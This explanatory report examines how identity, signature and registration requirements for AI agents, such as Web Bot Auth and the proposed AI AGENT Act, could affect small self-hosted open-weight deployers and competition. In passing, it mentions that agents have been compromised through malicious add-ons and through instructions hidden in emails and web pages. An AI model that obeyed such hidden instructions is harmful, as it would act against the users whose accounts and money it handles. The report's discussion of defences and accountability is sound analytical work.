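# Mandatory identity for AI agents: effects on competition and on open-weight deployers

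## What is agent identity, and who are the open-weight deployers it might exclude?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as browsing, buying or sending messages, with little human direction. Agent identity refers to ways of linking an agent to a person or company that can answer for it, and of giving information about the agent to the websites, banks and platforms it deals with. Governments, payment networks and web infrastructure companies are proposing identity requirements or starting to impose them, partly to deter fraud and partly to give injured parties someone to pursue. These requirements may be harder to meet for people and small firms that run their own agents than for a large AI company, which can attach an identity to every agent it runs. If the services these smaller deployers need turn them away, their easiest way to regain access may be to become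 the large company's customers.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei et al., 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots and ordinary software. Unlike a chatbot, which interacts only with its user, an agent interacts directly with the outside world, such as a flight-booking site. It can also work from vague instructions, whereas ordinary software needs exact ones. As a result, strangers have to deal with an agent whose actions they cannot easily predict.

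### Two ways to run a purchasing agent

Suppose a two-person firm that makes lamps uses an agent to buy supplies. Every evening the agent checks the stock, compares prices at a dozen wholesalers and places orders up to a limit the owners have set. The agent and its model run on a rented server. The model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run them on their own or rented hardware. The firm is the agent's deployer, the person or organisation that runs it. The agent is self-hosted because the firm runs it without going through an AI company. Each wholesaler's website is a relying service, the party that decides whether to admit the agent.

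A second lamp maker does the same job with a hosted agent. It pays a monthly fee to a large AI provider, a company such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic that sells access to its own models and agents. The provider runs the model and the software around it, so the provider is the deployer and the lamp maker is only a user.

The two orders may look identical to the wholesaler, but the provider has the second lamp maker's billing details, can keep logs and can switch the agent off. It may also vouch for the agent's traffic. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 leading agents as of the end of 2025 and found one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, that sent signed requests (web requests with a cryptographic signature that shows which key holder sent them). The first firm has no provider to do any of this. Chan and colleagues point out that no intermediary can monitor a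 locally run agent, and suggest that reports from the parties it deals with might fill some of the gap.

Running one's own agent no longer takes much expertise. FitzGerald (2026), in *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated*, describes an open-source agent whose central program runs on the user's device, stores memory and preferences there, and passes each task to whichever model the user has picked. A one-line command swaps Claude for DeepSeek. An OpenClaw user who picks Claude runs the software but rents the model, so they are not strictly self-hosted, but a rule that only fully hosted agents could satisfy would exclude them too. FitzGerald also concedes that users of modular agents carry more of the security burden themselves, and that attackers have compromised OpenClaw through malicious add-ons and through instructions hidden in emails and web pages. These risks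 give a wholesaler some reason to ask who is behind an agent's order.

### Identity binding, certification and bonds

People use "agent identity" for at least three demands, which ask quite different things of the lamp firm.

Identity binding links an agent or its actions to a person or company that can be held to account. Chan and colleagues divide it into two steps, authenticating the identity and then linking it to the agent. They compare it to the way a licence plate and a registry link a car to a driver. The name need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it for legal action, or the link could reveal only that some real person is responsible. In principle, the lamp firm could meet this requirement easily because it already has a company registration and a bank account.

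Certification is a checked statement about the agent's properties or conduct: which tools it can reach, how much autonomy it has, how it handles sensitive data. Binding lets the wholesaler identify whom to sue, but not judge whether the agent is likely to order 20,000 sockets instead of 200. Somebody has to examine the agent to judge that, and the lamp firm's agent is a one-off that changes whenever the owners swap the model. Chan and colleagues note that auditing AI developers and cloud companies might achieve little if many users modify and deploy their own agents. They also warn that certificates can be worthless or worse. The privacy-seal company TRUSTe often failed to check the websites it certified, and a 2009 analysis by Benjamin Edelman found sites with its seal less trustworthy than sites without it.

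A bond is a third party's promise to pay up to a set sum if the deployer causes harm and does not pay. A wholesaler with a claim on a bond can recover its loss without knowing much about the agent or who runs it. The insurer that issues the bond will want to know both, so it investigates instead of the wholesaler. Chan and colleagues mention insurance companies among the parties that might take responsibility for some of an agent's actions, though they do not propose bonds.

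Naming the model is different from all of these. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) separates the identity of a model from that of an agent. Anyone can copy the weights and run many instances at once, and two deployments of the same weights share one model-level identity however differently they behave. The wholesaler would therefore learn nothing about the lamp firm from a label reading "Qwen" (Alibaba's family of mostly open-weight models). A rule that admitted only agents on approved models could still shut out a whole class of deployers, whatever their individual conduct.

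It also matters who imposes the requirement. A legal mandate comes from a legislature or regulator. A de facto mandate is a requirement that no law imposes but that an agent must meet because important services refuse it otherwise. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) foresaw both routes. A government could oblige banks to obtain IDs from agents making large transactions, or services could choose to refuse or slow down agents without IDs. According to Otsuka and colleagues, the United States had no federal AI identity law as of April 2026. Even so, the lamp firm would face a de facto mandate if its dozen wholesalers all bought the same bot filter and that filter blocked agents without IDs. A statute can at least exempt small firms, and a court can review it.

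### What an agent ID contains

The 2024 paper treats an ID as an identifier plus a set of attributes. The identifier refers to an instance, which in practice means one user's session with one system. Chan and colleagues suggest a code for the system followed by a code for the instance. Attributes are any information that could help the other party decide how to treat the agent. The paper proposes three for a first version: a system card (the developer's document on what a system can do and how it fared in tests), a database of incidents involving the system, and links to any instances that created this one or that it created.

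The links would help investigators in cases like one of the paper's scenarios, where a user sets up an agent to run telephone scams and it spawns sub-agents, possibly through several AI companies. Police could start from a single call record and follow the links back to the original agent and its user. The paper reserves the user's name for high-stakes settings and suggests that perhaps only government authorities should see it. The ID on the second lamp maker's order might therefore carry a product version, a session code and a link to the system card, but no customer name.

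The wholesaler can rely on an ID only if the ID arrives unaltered, comes from its stated author, and belongs to the instance at hand, and if the wholesaler trusts that author. Existing cryptographic tools do much to meet the first three conditions. Chan and colleagues set aside the fourth as a complex social question, and it is probably the hardest for the lamp firm to meet. The firm can write and sign an ID for its own agent, but the wholesaler has never heard of the firm and has no reason to believe the contents. The firm needs an issuer, a body that grants or vouches for an identity or certificate and that the wholesaler already trusts.

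The 2024 paper acknowledges this problem. It works out an implementation for deployers in a narrower sense than the one used here, namely organisations that run AI systems for users, but not for people who run their own. The paper warns that if services start to require IDs, these people will need an easy way to get one. Otherwise, services could lock them out or leave them no choice but to go through a deployer. It points to Let's Encrypt, which automated the issuing of website certificates, as a possible model. A similar service could plug into the software that people already use to run models. The paper leaves the practical details to future work.

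Chan and colleagues also recommended limited experimentation with IDs, aimed at settings such as large payments and contact with humans, and wrote that agents without IDs should still get access to services. A hard mandate would go well beyond that proposal. In their 2025 paper, where the ID carries both certifications and bound identities, they add that one company's ID system might not recognise a rival's IDs, which could benefit dominant players by shutting competitors out. The lamp firm could then have a valid ID and still be refused by services that don't recognise it.

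### Who uses open-weight models

Use of open-weight models grew quickly in 2026, though their measured share depends heavily on what is counted. In September, the venture firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, commissioned a survey of 400 American enterprise decision-makers. According to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, open models' share rose from 11% to 19% in a year. The share is higher when measured in tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies meter use. Blake (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*, reports that the open-weight share of enterprise tokens on the data platform Databricks rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), which uses data from a service that routes requests from applications to models, shows that open-weight models accounted for 29%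 of tokens in June but under 4% of spending.

That gap between tokens and spending explains much of the appeal. In the Menlo figures, an open model costs about $0.13 per million tokens on average and a closed one about $0.70. The telecoms company AT&T processes some 45 billion tokens a day. About 40% of its AI workload runs on open models, with a target of 70% within a year, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), a Chinese report drawing on the *Financial Times*. Open models also give firms more control, because firms can retrain them on their own data. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) quotes a software executive who wants to avoid depending on a lab that might launch a competing product. Kulp found that open-weight models are still far from the norm in business but are more popular in highly regulated industries. Researchers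 use them heavily. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) found that 44.0% of 2026 scientific papers relying on a single model family used an open-weight one.

None of these figures is a count of self-hosted agents. A firm that reaches DeepSeek through a gateway is using an open-weight model on somebody else's computers. Even among the 10% of AI developers in the Menlo survey who retrain models, 91% rely on an outside partner. AT&T would presumably pass any identity check without noticing the cost, and a hosting company could vouch for its own customers. The worry about lock-out is therefore mainly about deployers like the lamp firm, which do everything themselves and aren't well known, and their number is unknown.

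Rules about models would reach further than rules about deployers. 观察者网 reports that Chinese models account for 89% of American enterprise spending on open models. A certification scheme that gave agents lower scores for using a Chinese model would therefore affect most of the open-weight market, possibly including firms as large as AT&T.

### How concentrated the supply of hosted agents is

A handful of companies supply most of the hosted agents that websites can recognise. HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026), a monthly count by a bot-detection company, gives these shares of agent traffic for August 2026:

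| Company | Agents counted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | Comet browser | 40.7% |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Atlas | about 31% |
| Anthropic | Claude extension for Chrome | 22% |

Together, the three companies account for about 94%. The count probably understates self-hosted agents, because it includes only agents that can be recognised, and Staufer and colleagues found that six of their 30 agents presented themselves to websites much as an ordinary Chrome browser would. HUMAN Security (2026) reported that Browserbase, which supplies browsers to developers who build their own agents, had 2.8% of the traffic in June after growing fourfold in a month, but its share was down to 2% by August. Other measures differ widely. The marketing firm BrightEdge attributes 96% of live AI activity on users' behalf to OpenAI alone.

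Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined rely on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, but Perplexity, the leader in traffic, is not one of those three. An identity rule could therefore strengthen the companies that sell agents, the companies that sell models, or both.

### What would count as entrenchment

A requirement entrenches large AI providers if it leaves them with a higher market share, higher prices or fewer new entrants than they would have had without it. Comparing the market before and after the rule isn't enough to show this, because the market changes a great deal anyway. By Menlo's figures, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took 69% of enterprise AI spending in 2026, up from 50% a year before. Someone might wrongly attribute that rise to a rule introduced in between. Shares also shift among the leaders. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) reports that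 ChatGPT's share of visits to generative AI websites fell from about 76% to 53% in the year to May 2026, while Gemini's rose from under 9% to 27–28%. Those figures are for chatbots, but agents' shares may be no more stable, since ChatGPT Agent's share of agent traffic more than tripled between July and August.

A rule can also exclude deployers without entrenching the providers. If every self-hosting lamp maker gave up and bought a hosted agent, the owners would lose something real, but the providers' 69% share would probably barely change. If a rule kept firms the size of AT&T from shifting work to open models, that should affect the providers' market share, and perhaps what they could charge.

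## How does an agent prove who runs it, and can a self-hosted agent do the same?

The usual ways for a website to recognise an automated visitor don't suit a firm with one rented server. Every web request carries a user-agent string, a line of text naming the program that sent it, but anyone can copy another program's name. Sites therefore also compare the visitor's network address with lists that well-known bot operators publish. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, explain that this is hard for small operators because a dedicated block of addresses is expensive, takes specialist knowledge to set up, and may come with a bad reputation from earlier use. The lamp firm could instead agree a password with each of its dozen wholesalers, but it would need another for every new site it tried.

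Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that puts a cryptographic signature on each request a bot makes. Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, introduced it in 2025. Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google designed it to work without an earlier relationship between the bot and the website, which is promising for unknown firms.

### How a signed request works

1. The deployer generates a pair of keys. The private key stays on its server, and the public key is for everyone to see. Only the private key can make a signature that the public key will confirm.
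2. The deployer publishes the public key in a small file on its own website, at a standard location.
3. Before each request, the agent's software signs the name of the target site, the address of the public key, and the times at which the signature starts and stops being valid.
4. The relying service reads the key's address from the request, downloads the key and keeps a copy for later visits.
5. The relying service checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has altered a signed part.

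The request for the lamp firm's evening stock check might look like this, with a note after each #. In a real request, each header goes on one line.

```
GET /sockets/e27 HTTP/1.1           # the page the agent wants
Host: wholesaler.example            # the target site
Signature-Agent:
  sig1="https://lamps.example"      # where the firm publishes its key
Signature-Input: sig1=(
  "@authority"                      # signed: the target site's name
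  "signature-agent";key="sig1");    # signed: the key's address
  created=1796493600;               # 18:00 UTC on 5 December 2026
  expires=1796493660;               # one minute later
  keyid="NFcW...";                  # which of the firm's keys to use
  tag="web-bot-auth"                # the purpose of the signature
Signature: sig1=:RdNF...:           # the signature itself
```

Signing the target site's name stops one wholesaler from reusing the signature to pose as the lamp firm at another. The time limit restricts reuse at the same site; Meunier and Major recommend at most 24 hours, and a deployer can choose much less. Until the signature expires, someone who captured the request above could attach its signature to a different request to the same wholesaler, because the signature doesn't cover the page requested or the contents.

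The agent can also sign the page address and a digest, a short fingerprint of the request's contents. This matters more for orders than for stock checks, because without the digest the signature would remain valid if someone changed an order for 200 sockets into one for 20,000. The draft standard makes the digest optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages, so the lamp firm would have to know to add it.

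### What signing costs a small deployer

The lamp firm needs a domain, a key and a signing library. A domain typically costs ten or fifteen dollars a year, and the firm probably has one already. Generating a key is free, and Meunier and Major list open-source signing code in TypeScript, Rust, Python, PHP and Ruby. Someone who can already run an open-weight model on a server could perhaps set this up in an afternoon.

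The firm has to replace its keys from time to time and keep the key file online. If a thief copies the private key, the firm can remove the public key from the file, but wholesalers will keep accepting the stolen key until their saved copies of the file expire. That could take a day with the settings in the draft's example, and the draft has no faster way to cancel a key.

Singh (2026), in *Hosted Key Directories for Web Bot Auth*, is less optimistic about small operators, many of whom run agents from home connections, laptops or short-lived cloud machines and may not control a permanent web address. Singh also built a working version and found that the services checking signatures did not fully follow the drafts. At least one major service rejected the current form of the header that gives the key's address and accepted only an older one. A large provider can call the service's engineers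 about such a mismatch, while the lamp firm might just see its orders fail.

Singh develops software for hosting other people's keys, so has some interest in the problem looking serious. The current draft partly avoids the problem by letting a deployer without a domain publish the key file at any secure web address, presumably including a page on someone else's hosting service. The relying service can then recognise that page without identifying its owner.

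### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature on the lamp firm's request proves that someone holding a key published at lamps.example signed it. Meunier and Major state that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. A fraudster can buy a domain, sign every request correctly, and switch to a new domain next week. The protocol is not designed to prevent this, because its purpose is to help honest agents that want websites to recognise them again.

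Web Bot Auth therefore completes only part of identity binding. It links a request to a web address, but something else has to link that address to a person or company that a court could reach. The lamp firm could post its registration number on its website for wholesalers to look up, but a fraudster could post the same number. Singh suggests that a company hosting keys could offer several levels of checking, from possession of the key, through control of a domain, to verified legal identity. The highest level would require someone to inspect documents, which costs more than running an automated check.

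The signature does let a wholesaler build a history with the firm. If orders signed from lamps.example arrive every evening for six months and the firm pays for all of them, the wholesaler has good reason to accept the next one without knowing anything about the model. But the protocol has no way to share the wholesaler's opinion of the firm with other wholesalers. The lamp firm would start from nothing with each new wholesaler, while an agent from OpenAI would come from a company whose reputation the wholesaler probably already knows.

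Self-hosting also reduces the deployer's privacy. When OpenAI signs a request from ChatGPT Agent, the signature identifies the product but not which of its users is behind the request. If one person runs an agent and signs with their own domain, every site can tell when that person returns, and sites that share data can link the visits. Meunier and Major warn against tying keys to individual people for this reason and suggest keys that stand for a role or a company. That works for the lamp firm, but not for a hobbyist with one agent, whose key would still identify a single person.

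### Publishing a key and getting it recognised

Anyone can publish a key without asking permission, but the company that filters a website's traffic often decides whether the key counts as a reason to admit the agent.

Cloudflare's programme is the best documented. Lee's *The age of agents* announced a "signed agent" category in August 2025. To qualify, an agent must generally be directed by end users rather than a single company. Its infrastructure or remote browser (a browser that runs on a server for someone else) must sign its requests with Web Bot Auth, and Cloudflare checks the signatures. The agent must also comply with Cloudflare's policy. Developers apply through a form, and Cloudflare planned to let its enterprise customers set one rule for all signed agents. A site could then admit every agent on the list without examining individual keys, which is why critics call Cloudflare a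 gatekeeper.

The first four members were ChatGPT Agent, Browserbase, Anchor Browser and Goose, an open-source agent designed to run locally, from the payments company Block. Goose's inclusion shows that Cloudflare doesn't exclude open-source software as such. But Cloudflare may not recognise every copy of Goose, because putting Block's private key in a program that anyone can download would give the key away. A person running Goose at home would need either their own key or a remote browser that signs for them.

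The lamp firm's agent doesn't fit the signed-agent category well, because a company directs it for its own purposes. Cloudflare's older "verified bots" list may be a better match. Lee gives the example of a Cloudflare tool that scans web addresses. It qualifies because its owner directs the traffic and it always identifies itself with its own signature. To join the list, the lamp firm would have to apply, supply a contact method and pass Cloudflare's review. It could also skip the application by sending its traffic through a recognised remote browser such as Browserbase. It would then keep its open-weight model but depend on Browserbase for access.

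Registries could spread this decision among more parties. Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025) proposes a text file that lists the web addresses of agents' keys. Anyone can write and host such a list, and a website can import several. Each agent can also publish a card giving its operator's name, a contact address and its expected request rate. A trade association of wholesalers could keep a list of small buyers, and the lamp firm would then need to convince only the association. But a list helps only if websites import it, and they may well use only the one supplied with their traffic filter. Singh argues that hand-picked lists of well-known services can handle tens of entries but not hundreds of thousands of independent operators.

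Singh's proposal is a shared directory, in which a company publishes the public keys of many deployers while each deployer keeps its private key. It compares with the other arrangements as follows:

| | Deployer publishes its own key | Hosting platform signs | Shared directory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who holds the private key | Deployer | Platform | Deployer |
| Does the identity survive a change of host? | Yes | No | Yes |
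| Work for the deployer | High | None | Low |

The main danger in a shared directory is that one tenant's spam could get the lamp firm blocked too. According to Singh, at least one widely used verification programme treats all the keys in a directory as a single agent. Singh recommends giving each tenant a separate subdomain, which existing software would already treat as a separate identity. Amazon faces the same problem with AgentCore, its platform for running agents. Cloudflare reports that Amazon's browser service started with one key for all its customers, and that Amazon intends to give each customer its own key once the protocol matures. The customers of a big platform may therefore get individual identities without publishing anything themselves.

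### Delegation credentials

So far the wholesaler knows which domain signed the request and perhaps that Cloudflare has listed it, but not whether the lamp firm's owners let the agent spend $5,000. A delegation credential provides this information. It is a signed statement of what a user or company allows an agent to do in its name.

The lamp firm's credential might name the agent's public key, list the dozen wholesalers, cap each order at $2,000 and expire at the end of the month. The owners would sign it with a key that the agent can't use. The wholesaler would check the owners' signature on the credential, then check that the agent named in it signed the order. The wholesaler would reject a $3,000 order even if the agent's signature was valid. These limits would reduce the damage if a malicious web page tricked the agent, and the signatures would give both sides evidence if the owners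 later disowned an order.

Self-hosting is not much of a handicap here, because the firm grants the permission whichever model it uses. It is harder to show that the key on the credential belongs to someone entitled to spend the firm's money. A large provider can tie the permission to a customer's account and payment card. The lamp firm's bank could do something similar without examining the model, since it already knows who the owners are.

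Web Bot Auth does not cover delegation. Meunier and Major give an example in which Alice's agent uses a remote browser and both sign the request. The two signatures show that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it. Other groups are working on the problem, including the OAuth group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. OAuth lets a person give one app limited access to their account on another. The IETF (2026) listed a presentation on use cases and gaps in agent authorisation for the group's July 2026 session, which suggests that the design was still some way from settled.

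### Who runs it, which model it runs and how it will behave

A wholesaler might want to know three things about an agent, and each is harder to prove than the one before.

The lamp firm can show who runs its agent. It needs a signature and a trustworthy link from its domain to the company. The large provider is better known and more convenient, but its signature is no stronger mathematically.

Showing which model the agent runs is much harder for a self-hosted deployer. If OpenAI signs a statement that one of its own models produced an order, the wholesaler has fairly good reason to believe it, because OpenAI controls the weights, its customers can't alter them, and it has a reputation to lose. The signature still proves only that OpenAI made the statement, so the wholesaler is relying on the company's word. The lamp firm can sign a statement that it runs an unmodified copy of Qwen, and it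 might be liable if that were false. But because the firm has the weights on its own server, it could retrain them, remove the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, or replace the model overnight, and the wholesaler would see the same signature as before.

Developers who don't run open-weight models can face this difficulty too. Staufer and colleagues point out that ChatGPT Agent's developer controls both the model and the software around it, whereas most chat agents depend on another company's model. A start-up that builds an agent on Claude would need Anthropic to confirm which model handled a request. Anthropic could do that from its own records, but nobody could do the same for the lamp firm.

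Hardware attestation could partly replace the missing provider. Some processors can run a program in a protected area and report what they loaded. The chip takes a fingerprint of the software at start-up, that software takes a fingerprint of the model's weights, and the chip signs the result with a key the manufacturer built in. The wholesaler compares the fingerprints with those of approved software and a published model. The agent's signing key also has to stay inside the protected area, or the firm could get a report on one model and sign requests from another.

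The lamp firm would need to rent a machine with the right features, which are found mainly in data-centre hardware. An ordinary desktop with a gaming card would usually lack them. Attestation is also more convincing from a rented server than from a machine the deployer owns, because an owner has physical access to the chip and plenty of time to attack it. The requirement would therefore push independent deployers towards cloud companies.

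The bigger drawback may be losing the freedom to change the model. Any retraining produces new weights with a new fingerprint. If the firm taught its model the names of its parts, the new version would not match anything on the wholesaler's list until someone examined it and added it. An attestation rule with a short list of approved models would therefore remove much of the benefit of using an open-weight model. A rule that accepted any fingerprint if the deployer reported changes would preserve that benefit, but the wholesaler would learn little about an unfamiliar model.

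Claims about how the agent will behave are the hardest to support, because behaviour also depends on the agent's instructions, its tools and whatever it reads while working. A perfectly attested copy of Qwen could still order 20,000 sockets because the owners typed the wrong limit. The wholesaler needs test results or a track record, and large providers supply few test results. Staufer and colleagues found safety documents specific to the agent, rather than the underlying model, for only four of their 30 agents: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. They found third-party testing for three of the 30. If services began to demand such documents, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have a head start over both other commercial developers and the lamp firm.

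### The standard and its use in late 2026

Web Bot Auth was still a draft in late 2026. specification.website's *Web Bot Auth*, a guide for web developers, reports that the IETF's working group adopted Meunier and Major's text as its first official document in September. The group has taken over the text and can still change the details. It was already behind schedule, since its charter, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, set April 2026 as the date for submitting finished specifications for approval.

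The charter excludes three things from the group's work: identifying end users, assigning reputations to bots, and distinguishing non-participating bots from ordinary browsers. It commits the group to considering the burden on bot operators, avoiding bottlenecks and addressing the effects on the openness of the web. Nottingham (2026), in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots*, sees a chance for authentication to put small bots on a more equal footing with large ones. That could happen if sites admit unfamiliar signers and judge them by their conduct.

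The working group has also discussed *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026), which describes a system that would let a site admit wanted bots and limit their request rates without tying any request to a particular sender. This would suit a hobbyist who doesn't want a trackable domain, but it would give a wholesaler harmed by a bot less information for tracing the sender. The IETF's agenda (2026) for the group's July meeting allotted 40 minutes each to this proposal and to signatures.

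Staufer and colleagues' index, now a year old, is still the best count of adoption. Of its 30 agents, only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests, and seven published stable user-agent strings and network addresses that a site could use to check them. For 21 agents, the researchers found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent was an AI. Makers of business platforms generally left disclosure to the companies deploying the agents. The researchers relied on public documents and correspondence with developers and did not test the agents' traffic, so some agents may disclose more than their makers have documented. The index also left out agents that take software engineering skill to set up, so it reveals little about deployers like the lamp firm.

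More companies took part during 2026. Google was testing signatures with some of the agents it hosts and called the protocol experimental, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Web Bot Auth* (2026). The specification.website guide lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity among the companies that publish keys. Those three supply nearly all the agent traffic that HUMAN Security recognises, so the signed share of traffic could be much larger than one agent in 30 suggests. But a company may publish keys for its own crawlers and leave its users' agents unsigned. *Web Bot Auth directory*, from the website-analysis company Lumar, reports that Amazon's AgentCore signs by default and that Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai check signatures. It nevertheless describes the practice as niche on the open web.

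With so few signers, a site can't sensibly refuse every unsigned request, because it would turn away nearly all human visitors. Meunier and Major write that a site can't infer anything about a sender from a missing signature, including whether the sender is a bot. A site that wants to demand signatures only from agents must first detect them by other means. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) develops one such method, which combines several kinds of technical fingerprint to attribute traffic to particular web agents. Until detection is reliable, a signature requirement will mostly affect deployers who are honest about running a bot, while an agent that imitates Chrome well enough may never be asked for a signature.

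## Who requires agent identity now, and who proposes to?

Agents don't have to sign their requests on most of the web. Legislators, standards bodies and payment companies could change that, though they are asking agents for quite different things. The most detailed proposal is the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act, or AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced on 21 July 2026 as S. 5051. It would require large online platforms to build a dedicated entrance for agents and open it to outside agents on fair terms. Whoever runs an agent would have to register before the agent could use that entrance. The right of access might help a small deployer more than the registration rule would hurt it.

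### Which agents and platforms the AI AGENT Act covers

Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) says he released a discussion draft on 29 June to collect comments before introducing the bill. According to the official record, the introduced version has the same length as the draft, 25 pages, and the same list of existing statutes (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026), so Warner probably changed little in the three weeks between them. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes four main parts of the introduced bill, all of which were in the draft: a right for users to delegate to agents, a duty on platforms to let registered agents in, duties that agents owe their users, and registration. The detailed clauses discussed below come from the draft (Senator Mark Warner's office, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026), and the introduced wording may differ in places.

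The draft applies to "custodial user agents", which it defines as any software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform on their behalf, within set limits and with permission the user can withdraw. The definition doesn't require an AI model, so a simple script that reorders printer paper could count.

A platform is large if it had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. The definition covers shops, social media, personal finance and AI services. The lamp firm's dozen wholesalers fall far below that threshold, so they would not have to demand registration and could keep refusing the firm's agent for any reason. ChatGPT probably has enough American users to qualify as a large platform, so OpenAI might have to admit other companies' agents to its service as well as register the agents it sells.

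The bill matters to the lamp firm only if the firm's agent also uses a big platform, for example to buy packaging on a marketplace the size of Amazon. The draft doesn't quite settle whether a firm can claim the right to delegate. The clause is headed "Individual's right of delegation" but gives the right to "each end user", which the draft doesn't define. In *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), the July summary from Senator Mark Warner's office, customers can be individuals or businesses, so the lamp firm would probably qualify.

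### What registration would involve

The lamp firm would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, before its agent used the marketplace's interface. A hobbyist whose agent only does their own shopping would also register, because the draft's definition of a provider explicitly includes people who run an agent only for themselves. OpenAI would register once, and that registration would cover all its customers.

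Davis Wright Tremaine reads the introduced bill as assuming that consumers will get agents from third parties. That assumption may just describe the usual case. If Warner did drop the clause on people who run their own agents, the change would hurt them more than it helped, because the right to enter a platform comes with registration. The rights to an explanation and an appeal after a refusal also belong to providers.

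The draft mentions no registration fee. It allows the FTC to accept self-attestation, in which the provider declares that it meets the rules without a prior check. For the lamp firm, that might mean filling in a form. But the FTC doesn't have to offer this option, and either the FTC or a recognised certification body must still evaluate each registration within 180 days. The draft is unclear about whether the agent can use the platform during the evaluation. Access depends on registration, and evaluation comes afterwards, which suggests that the agent can. However, the July summary describes a registry that would "approve" services. A six-month wait would be inconvenient for OpenAI, but it could make registering pointless for a hobbyist.

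The draft ties registration to the provider and does not require the provider to name the model its agent runs, so the lamp firm could replace Qwen with DeepSeek without registering again. For self-hosted deployers, this is a large advantage over any scheme based on approved models.

Certification is optional under the draft. A recognised certifier publishes standards at least as strict as the bill's duties and periodically assesses agents against them. A certified provider gets a rebuttable presumption of compliance, so the FTC treats it as meeting its duties until evidence shows otherwise. The lamp firm could forgo certification, but it would have a weaker position in any dispute. Certification could also become mandatory in practice if platforms started treating uncertified agents as suspect, although the bill's fair-access rule would give the firm grounds to object.

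Certifiers have to be independent, but the test is loose. The FTC could not recognise a body that gets most of its revenue from one provider or platform, or is owned or controlled by one. Three large AI providers could still together supply nearly all of a certifier's income. If they also helped write its standards, those standards might fit hosted agents much better than self-hosted ones.

The official reason for registration is to stop malicious software from posing as a helpful agent. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, from Senator Mark Warner's office, gives the example of "This Is Your Digital Life", the app through which the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained Facebook users' data. This is a good reason to register an agent that a stranger offers to thousands of people, but a much weaker one to register the lamp firm's agent, which works only on the firm's own accounts.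 A platform may still want to know who is responsible if that agent places fraudulent orders, but a verified customer account might be enough.

### Duties and fines

Registered agents would owe their users duties like those of a trustee. They would have to protect the user's data, follow the user's directions, avoid foreseeable harm to the user, act with ordinary care and keep real-time records of what they do. They could not use the data for advertising or profiling. They could not pass the user's authority to an AI system that another company operates unless the user specifically agreed and the other system accepted the same duties.

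Most of these duties are easy to meet for someone who runs an agent for themselves. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the data rules to strain businesses that depend on behavioural advertising, but a hobbyist has no interest in profiling their own shopping. If the model and software run on the hobbyist's computer, no other company's AI system is involved. Record-keeping takes some setup, but a log of the agent's actions is useful anyway.

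Users also cannot waive the duties by contract or consent, so a hobbyist who knowingly lets an untested model manage their own savings could break the law by harming themselves. The FTC would be unlikely to pursue such a case, but the possibility might deter a careful person from registering. An exemption from the duties for people who are their own only user would solve this without removing them from the register.

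The draft treats each affected user as a separate violation, so fines depend on how many people are affected. The hobbyist could face one violation and a large provider millions, which makes the bill considerably lighter on small deployers, at least in this respect.

### When a platform could refuse an agent

Under the draft, a platform may refuse an agent whose provider hasn't registered, and the provider cannot appeal. It may also exclude agents that repeatedly help with fraud or whose users have withdrawn permission. Otherwise, it must offer access on "fair, reasonable, and nondiscriminatory terms". If it connects its own agent, it must offer competing agents an equivalent interface. The platform can charge for unusually heavy use, in proportion to the cost, complexity and risk, though one order an evening should be well below any reasonable threshold. A provider can ask the FTC to review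 the charge.

Platforms can also set privacy and security standards, which they must file with the FTC for publication. If the marketplace decides that the lamp firm's agent stores passwords carelessly, it must explain the problem to the firm, send the FTC a report and allow time for a fix. The draft provisionally sets this period at 14 days. The marketplace can keep the agent out until the firm has shown that the problem is gone. The firm can then appeal to the FTC, which may restore access if the refusal was arbitrary or the marketplace's own evidence didn't support it.

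The draft gives the FTC no deadline for deciding an appeal. Arguing for months can be worthwhile for a large provider because the refusal may affect many customers. The lamp firm would probably buy its packaging elsewhere instead. The appeal may still help small deployers indirectly, since the FTC must publish platforms' reports of refusals with private details removed. Journalists and competitors could then see any pattern of refusing self-hosted agents.

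A platform could most easily shut out open-weight models through the security standards. These must be reasonably necessary to address a threat and consistent with industry best practice. A marketplace might argue that only agents with hardware attestation, or agents on a short list of models, are safe enough. The FTC would have to decide whether this was really a security measure, and the draft gives it little guidance.

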